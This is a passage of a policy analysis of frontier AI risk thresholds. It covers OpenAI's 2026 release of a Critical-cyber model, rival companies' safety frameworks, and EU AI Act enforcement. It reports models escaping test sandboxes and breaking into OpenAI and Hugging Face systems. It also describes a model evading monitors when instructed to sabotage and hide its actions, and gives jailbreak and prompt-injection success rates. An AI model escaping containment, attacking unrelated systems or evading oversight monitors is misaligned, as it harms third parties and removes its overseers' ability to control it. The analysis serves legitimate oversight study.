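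The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would know that OpenAI had changed its standard and could ask why. The third condition is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards, since almost any safeguards would be more protective. In that case, protection would depend mostly on the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Competitors' models can affect the decision even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause. When the advisory group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The duty to announce an adjustment does not clearly apply to this routine assessment. OpenAI thus defines several dangerous abilities against fixed baselines, such as the tools available in 2021, but decides how much protection they require using a baseline that changes with other companies'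 deployments. It did not invoke the competitor clause when it announced its decision on Astra.

### July and August 2026: the incident and the pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from internal cybersecurity evaluations, which were run with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the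 model could do.

Astra was not involved in the incident, but OpenAI had underestimated what a model could do, and every threshold in the framework depends on such estimates. OpenAI also began pausing work immediately afterwards, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra, so it is harder to tell how much of the later delay resulted from the Critical threshold.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. It also promised to test the model with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. Axios'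 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

The framework required a halt, not a slowdown. OpenAI could argue that this requirement applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that in early August it merely couldn't rule this out. However, its governance framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold in exactly that situation, "out of an abundance of caution". A better argument is that the halt ends once the company specifies adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was specifying stricter controls as it went. On that reading, OpenAI may have complied with the clause, but the clause required very little, since a company could satisfy it by writing a document.

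OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of other tasks stayed paused.

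In the new monitoring system described in the same post, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, because it needed an approach that went beyond the current one, and that it intended to involve external organisations.

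### September 2026: Critical, and sufficiently safe

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It had also used several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

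In the same post, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. The public therefore learned on the same day that the model had reached the highest danger level and that the company considered the danger adequately controlled. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then expand access for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a date for the general release. The general release came two days later, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

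OpenAI set the standard Astra had to meet. Its post requires safeguards against two routes to severe harm. They must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended critical systems, and they must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. OpenAI does not attribute either requirement to an outside body or state how often a safeguard may fail and still count as robust.

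One of its test results shows why this matters. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, which use prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. But suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model. An attacker who made 20 attempts would then succeed at least once with probability

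1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83.

The real risk may be far lower, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further defences behind the model, including automated classifiers and restrictions on suspicious accounts. But we can't judge from a refusal rate of 91.5 percent whether the whole system is safe enough. We would also need an estimate of how often attacks get through every layer and a decision about the highest acceptable rate, and OpenAI's post contains neither.

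The evidence on unauthorised actions was mixed. OpenAI placed decoy targets in very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in about 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors on which the second requirement partly relies. When testers instructed it to sabotage OpenAI's services and hide its actions, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert. A separate monitor that could see all of its actions and reasoning, and that OpenAI had tuned to miss very little, caught nearly every attempt.

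OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unwelcome result. It said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not say what the limit was. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations to explain that finding no failures in these tests did not prove that Astra was reliable in other settings.

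### Who approved the release, and what outsiders saw

In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI does not name the person who accepted Astra's residual risk; the closest the announcement comes is the phrase "We believe". Under the framework, that person should have been the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI does not disclose what the group recommended, whether any member disagreed, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. It also gives no estimate of the residual risk.

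Outsiders tested parts of the system before release. The security company Gray Swan measured whether hidden instructions in documents and websites could make Astra do something harmful. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported external attempts to defeat the model's refusals. These tests are useful checks on particular safeguards, but they don't show whether the safeguards together meet a Critical standard. The 1 September post reports no findings from the government agencies and safety organisations that OpenAI had promised to work with in August. The public had two days between the announcement and the release, and received the system card only on release day.

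OpenAI has since arranged broader external review. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors may give the public a much better view of future decisions, but they came too late for Astra's release. Under the current framework, OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

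External review also depends on what employees feel free to tell the reviewers. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

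These accounts do not establish who is right or link the dismissals to the Astra decision. Still, the Preparedness Framework relies on employees to report possible violations. If staff came to believe they could be fired for being candid with an evaluator, this safeguard would weaken, whatever the reason for these dismissals.

### The rewritten framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered some early guidelines and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include the rewritten framework.

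On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company uses during research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, after learning that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. This describes current practice, which OpenAI can change as it learns, whereas a framework would also commit the company to something in advance.

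The delay matters more because OpenAI has continued to build on Astra. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the system card for dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model, but it now has products based on one and has not yet updated the framework.

### Did the threshold work?

There is a good case that the threshold worked. OpenAI defined Critical in April 2025 and did not change the definition when a valuable model reached it. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its threshold for novel weapons shortly before reporting that its models did not meet it. OpenAI raised the alarm when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. It then held back training, accepted a substantial computing cost and restricted some of the model's most commercially interesting abilities. Without a threshold, a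 company under competitive pressure might have treated the same test results as a selling point.

The evidence that the threshold caused the pause in training is weaker. OpenAI attributes the two-week halt to the need to secure its systems after the Hugging Face incident, and its August post cites both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The threshold clearly led to extra controls on Astra, but whether it alone would have stopped a large training run is uncertain.

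On the other reading, OpenAI wrote the passing standard when it needed one. The framework had left the Critical standard blank, and the company filled it in while preparing the model for release, then judged that the model had passed. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a standard written in 2025 would have been guesswork. The July incident exposed weaknesses that it had not anticipated, and rules written afterwards were probably better as a result. That is a reason to write the standard late, but it does not explain why the people who wanted to release the model should also decide what counted as safe enough.

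The second reading seems to me more important for anybody exposed to the risk. A fixed definition of danger usefully made OpenAI stop and examine the model, but it did not limit how much risk OpenAI could then accept. Nobody outside the company could say whether OpenAI would have kept Astra unreleased if it had refused 80 percent of the jailbreak requests instead of 91.5 percent.

OpenAI published part of its standard, the rules on monitoring and isolation, on 18 August, which gave others ten days to examine it before the large run resumed. It could also have published the results it required from its safeguards against misuse before reporting the actual results. Outsiders would still have had no vote, but they could have objected to the requirements before they knew that Astra had met them.

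## The Seoul commitments and the other developers' frameworks

OpenAI decided by itself what would make Astra safe enough, although it had agreed two years earlier that outsiders should help define such limits. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed voluntary promises, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

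### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The UK government said in its press release that companies would take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". Under the commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies should also consider test results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate".

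This is some way short of ratification. A government could comment on a threshold, but the company would still be the one to adopt it and would judge when it was appropriate to ask for comment. However, the signatories accepted in principle that deciding which risks were intolerable was not up to them alone.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found frameworks from twelve companies and named six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published one, including the Chinese companies Zhipu and Minimax and France's Mistral. Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

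### Three frameworks revised in 2026

Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, revised its own in June. The table draws on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

| Developer | One threshold | Who accepts the risk | How the company expresses the accepted level |
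|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) | "The appropriate governance function" | "An acceptable level", without a number |
| Meta | The model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Ratings of critical, high, and moderate or lower |
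| xAI | Risks must be "determined to be acceptable", using risk tiers that xAI does not publish | Not named | No number |

Google DeepMind does not identify the people behind its "governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that the company replaced the names of three internal councils with this phrase in a September 2025 revision. The same revision removed a numerical example from the threshold for automated AI research, which had given a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of "substantially accelerating" and afterwards referred only to acceleration from historical rates. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a new, lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, but describes the governance section as thin and external accountability as limited.

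The baselines in Google DeepMind's framework differ in the same way as OpenAI's. For the weapons threshold, the company compares the model's help with a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider that a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

Meta's revision made its threshold easier to reach. The previous version applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that greatly helped attackers might not have met it if another tool would also have worked. Under the new wording, a substantial contribution is enough. The Meta framework is also clearer than the other two about who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model's risk before safeguards, and either of them can later approve deployment or ask for more work, though another passage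 requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Senior staff make the decision, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The best-known Chinese framework was published in 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute rather than a large commercial developer, with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It sets two lines for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line, an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable level of risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. The wording of the red line is close to that of the Seoul commitments. The framework is guidance, not a Chinese state rule, so a developer that adopts it still makes its own decision.

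### What a permitted failure rate says about risk

xAI used to publish numbers. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave an example of a possible limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. The example was a score of 15 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for the average expert virologist. The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out in August without any limit of this kind. By November, Grok 4.1 scored 61 percent on the text questions in that test. xAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test, so the score shows what the model knew and not what a member of the public could get out of it. But a 15 percent limit on knowledge would have ruled the model out.

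The August framework instead introduced two limits on behaviour, which xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated in December as its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment:

- The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

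The first limit is hard to turn into a statement about danger to the public, although it sounds like one. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten restricted questions, and the system answers exactly 5 percent of such questions on the benchmark. The system could get that score in two very different ways.

In one case, every attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, and the attacker can keep rewording the question. Each answer then takes 20 attempts on average, so all ten take about 200. That would be tedious, but anyone planning a biological attack could readily do it unless the company noticed and closed the account.

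In the other case, the system always answers the same 5 percent of questions and refuses the rest however the attacker words them. If the ten questions are a random selection, the chance that the system answers all of them is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about 1 in 10 trillion. The benchmark result is the same in both cases, and the attacker almost certainly succeeds in the first and fails in the second.

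xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) suggests that rewording does help. The filter that screens users' questions missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions when testers asked them directly, which is inside the limit. It missed 20 percent when they added a prompt injection, text designed to trick the filter. For chemistry, the figure rose from 0 to 12 percent. The model behind the filter may still refuse, so the whole system should do better than this. But the framework does not specify whether the 1 in 20 limit applies to direct questions or to questions from someone trying to get round the safeguards, and only the second group is likely to include many attackers.

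Even a perfectly measured answer rate would capture only one factor in an attacker's chance of success, which is itself only part of expected harm. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 would be the same whether ten or ten thousand people a year tried to build a weapon with Grok, although the risk would differ by a factor of a thousand. xAI could have derived the limit from an acceptable yearly risk, but its framework gives no such derivation.

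The limit on dishonesty is even further from a level of risk. MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first ask the model something in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then find out separately what it believes, and count a lie if the two conflict. xAI reports a rate of 0.49 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, up from 0.43 for Grok 4. It therefore met the limit by about ten questions. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the margin of error is roughly

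1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1000) ≈ 0.03,

so the test could not distinguish this model from one slightly over the limit.

A larger test would fix that problem, but the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raises a deeper one. It objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the danger of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. That seems broadly right. A model might often tell convenient falsehoods without ever trying to escape human control, and one that answered all 1,000 questions honestly might still sabotage its developer in a rare situation the test did not include. Less lying is probably a good sign, but nobody has shown that the danger becomes unacceptable at 50 percent.

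In June 2026, xAI dropped both limits. Its framework now refers to acceptance criteria, risk tiers and safety margins without publishing any of them. The old limits were poor measures of risk, so there was a reasonable case for replacing them. But outsiders could at least compare 0.49 with 0.50 and argue about whether passing meant anything, which they can't do with unpublished tiers.

### How the frameworks scored

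Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, and could score up to 100 percent. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have scored 54 percent.

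Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the study's term for the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Google DeepMind scored 4 percent, and the median was 7. A company that copied the best features of the others would have scored only 23 percent.

These scores were low even though part of the grade required no numbers. The graders divided the definition into three parts: a tolerance stated in words, one that combines a described scenario with a probability, and one that gives both severity and probability as numbers. Meta earned 75 percent on the first part by describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud. No developer scored above 10 percent on the second part or above zero on the third. xAI had specified a severity of more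 than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and OpenAI thousands of deaths, but neither stated the highest probability of such an event it would accept.

The exact percentages warrant caution. SaferAI based its criteria on a framework that its own staff had helped to write, and it contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study graded written commitments, so a careful company could score worse than a careless one that wrote a more detailed document. The study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share test results. It also states that no company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, which seems to overlook xAI's limit of 1 in 20. The grades predate the 2026 versions of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks. None of this seriously weakens the finding on risk tolerance, because readers can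 check whether a document contains a probability.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, covers a wider range of safety practices. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with external testers. Its low score for risk tolerance in the earlier study illustrates that a company can lead on measuring risk without saying how much of it the public should bear.

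### Whom the companies consulted

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators when setting their risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve companies scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, neither of which is public consultation or regulatory guidance. The study therefore found no documented case of the kind of input the Seoul commitments described.

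A zero does not rule out private consultation with governments, and some companies have published the names of outside advisers. In December 2025, xAI credited SecureBio, RAND, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, with helping it identify which steps in making a biological or chemical weapon Grok should not assist with. This included input from xAI's home government, which was probably useful, but it concerned which steps are dangerous. xAI did not credit any of its advisers with choosing or endorsing the 1 in 20 limit. The June 2026 framework no longer credits any outside organisation with identifying these steps.

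Meta likewise invites outside experts to its workshops on possible catastrophes "where relevant", and notes that for some risks these must include government officials, because they have specialised knowledge. Google DeepMind writes that it may engage governments to inform its practices where appropriate. The 2026 xAI framework lists community consultations and interviews with lay people as ways to gather information about a model's effects. In each case, outsiders contribute to the risk assessment, but the company decides what risk is acceptable.

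### Is it too early for numbers?

The industry's main defence, which the Frontier Model Forum has also made, is that risks are still too hard to measure. On this view, a description such as "significant uplift" is more honest than a probability that nobody can support.

This argument has considerable merit. Anterola and colleagues could not justify any numerical limit for biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues found that the best available practices added up to 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, and suggested that the methods needed for the latter may not exist yet. xAI's limits also show how a number can give a false impression of rigour, since a company that wrote "1 in 20" had not necessarily thought harder about public risk than one that wrote "substantially contribute".

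But the defence applies to estimates of risk, not to the choice of how much risk to tolerate. A company can say that it aims to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 even if it cannot show that its model meets that level. It could then admit that its evidence is weak and explain how it dealt with the uncertainty. If even that seems too precise, it could make a commitment in words, such as a promise not to release a model if most of its outside experts thought the release would probably lead to an additional mass-casualty attack within ten years. Most people would find that standard far too lax, but they would be able to see this and object.

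Immature measurement also does not explain the lack of consultation. Even without better benchmarks, a company can ask its government or the public how much risk would be tolerable and who should get the benefit of the doubt. If anything, weak evidence makes asking more urgent, because more of the decision then rests on judgment.

Companies can fairly reply that they cannot organise this alone. Public comment on a weapons threshold is difficult when the relevant details are dangerous to publish, and no company can make a government adopt a risk level. Governments therefore share the blame for what followed Seoul. They welcomed a promise that companies would seek their input, but let the companies decide when that input was appropriate.

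## The European Union: companies set the criteria, regulators review them

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, a few weeks after the Seoul summit. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. Elected legislators required companies to control these risks but did not decide how much risk could remain.

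### Which models the Act covers

The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is about a month of work for 10,000 chips each performing 400 trillion operations a second. The threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

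The Commission can also designate other models, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel. It announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the Commission press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

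### How the Code of Practice turns the duty into a procedure

The details are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

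The Code's fourth commitment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, concerns the acceptance of risk. A company that signs agrees to take these steps:

1. It defines tiers for each systemic risk. It must describe the tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. (For a few less familiar risks, the company may use other criteria.)
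2. It explains how it will use the tiers, and justifies why this keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.
3. It adds a safety margin to these criteria.
4. It compares the model with its criteria, including the margin.
5. It proceeds with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risks again.

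CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The second step fills a gap in that practice. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards and found that the companies tended not to justify their choice of thresholds.

But two companies can follow every step, with a measurable tier, a safety margin and a documented comparison, and still accept very different risks. In the earlier invented example, 20 percent of novices wrote a workable protocol with a model's help. Suppose one company sets its limit at 50 percent, another sets it at 5 percent, and each halves its limit as a safety margin. The model's 20 percent result is below the first company's reduced limit of 25 percent, but eight times the second company's reduced limit of 2.5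 percent.

A regulator could tell the two apart by reading their justifications. In the example, the first company tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, ten times what the second tolerates. However, a company may define its tiers by capabilities alone, so it need not state that figure in writing. METR (2025) has published a framework template, based mainly on the Code, with a section on accepting risk and placeholders for companies to fill in.

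The Code also calls for each company to state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed and, if so, through what process. A company can comply by saying that they have no influence.

### Who wrote the Code and who endorsed it

The Commission appointed independent experts, rather than the companies, to lead the drafting of the Code, according to the experts' statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. AI Frontiers reports that the chairs Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald drafted the safety chapter with six vice-chairs. More than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others contributed to the Code as a whole. This consultation was much wider than any developer had held on its own framework, but it covered the procedure, not a particular level of risk.

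On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to comply with the Act. Both bodies have authority over the people exposed to the risk, and they endorsed a method for deciding what risk is acceptable. This falls short of ratification because they did not adopt a specific level of risk.

Companies then chose whether to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses is still subject to the Act, but the Commission has no agreed procedure to check its work against.

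### Whether the AI Office can reject a company's level

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does not license them before release. Signatories send it their frameworks and a report on each model, including their reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. The Office can reject a company's acceptable risk level indirectly, in three ways.

The Commission can find that a company has not complied with the AI Act, for example because its justification is missor its tests are too weak to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can then fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

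The Commission can also test the model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may demand access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access the company's employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

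In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The same regulation allows it to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears, on a first look, to have broken the Act.

These powers are much stronger than those of any external reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI. They work best against a company that has been careless or has hidden something. They are harder to use against a company that follows the Code, estimates the risk well and openly accepts more of it than the AI Office would like. That company could argue that it used the method the Commission had endorsed. The Office could reply that the duty to mitigate comes from the Act, and that following a voluntary code does not settle whether a model is dangerous. The Office's reading seems better, because its power to restrict a model requires serious concern about the risk,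 not a breach of the Code. But the Office would still have to persuade a court that the risk was too high, and the Act sets no maximum level of risk that it could cite.

Signatories to the Code recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The Office could use this principle to challenge a company whose tests are worse than its competitors'. Comparing companies is less useful for judging how much risk they accept, since the whole industry may tolerate too much.

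### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, had found supervision before August very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

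Much of the Commission's attention has gone to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier urged developers to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

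Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened and how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

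People familiar with the matter said that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. None of the reported questions directly challenges the level of risk either company accepts, although the questions about Article 55 may touch on it. There is no public sign that the Office has rejected a company's acceptance criteria.

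Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the two incidents under investigation, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Stanciuc's account includes the contrary view that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Companies that sign the Code promise to stop developing a model, as well as to withhold it, if its risks are unacceptable. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to enforce the promise to stop development, even though a model can do serious damage before it reaches the market.

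The Office's capacity is a further constraint. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, but when it assesses their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may make it harder to use the evaluators who know the models best because they already work with the companies.

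### The second route: technical standards

The Act's other set of rules, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, does refer to an acceptable level of risk. Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It also requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but the provider makes it first because it runs the risk management process.

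In 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write methods for meeting these requirements. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may use another method, but they have to prove that it is good enough.

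The committee missed its April 2025 deadline for the standards. In October 2025, the risk-management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft, and CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, which would have left providers with a legal duty but no agreed method for meeting it.

A 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The delay doesn't affect the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been enforcing since August. But standards may come to matter for those models too, because Article 55 allows developers to rely on the Code only until a European standard replaces it.

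### What the international standards assume about who decides

Committees that write rules on AI risk can draw on two traditions that differ on whose tolerance for risk counts. ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for committees that write safety requirements into other standards.

| | ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
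|---|---|---|
| What risk means | The effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| What makes a risk tolerable | The organisation's own decision about how much risk to take | Acceptance in a given context, based on "the current values of society" |
| Who applies this in practice | Top management | The committee writing the standard, then the manufacturer |

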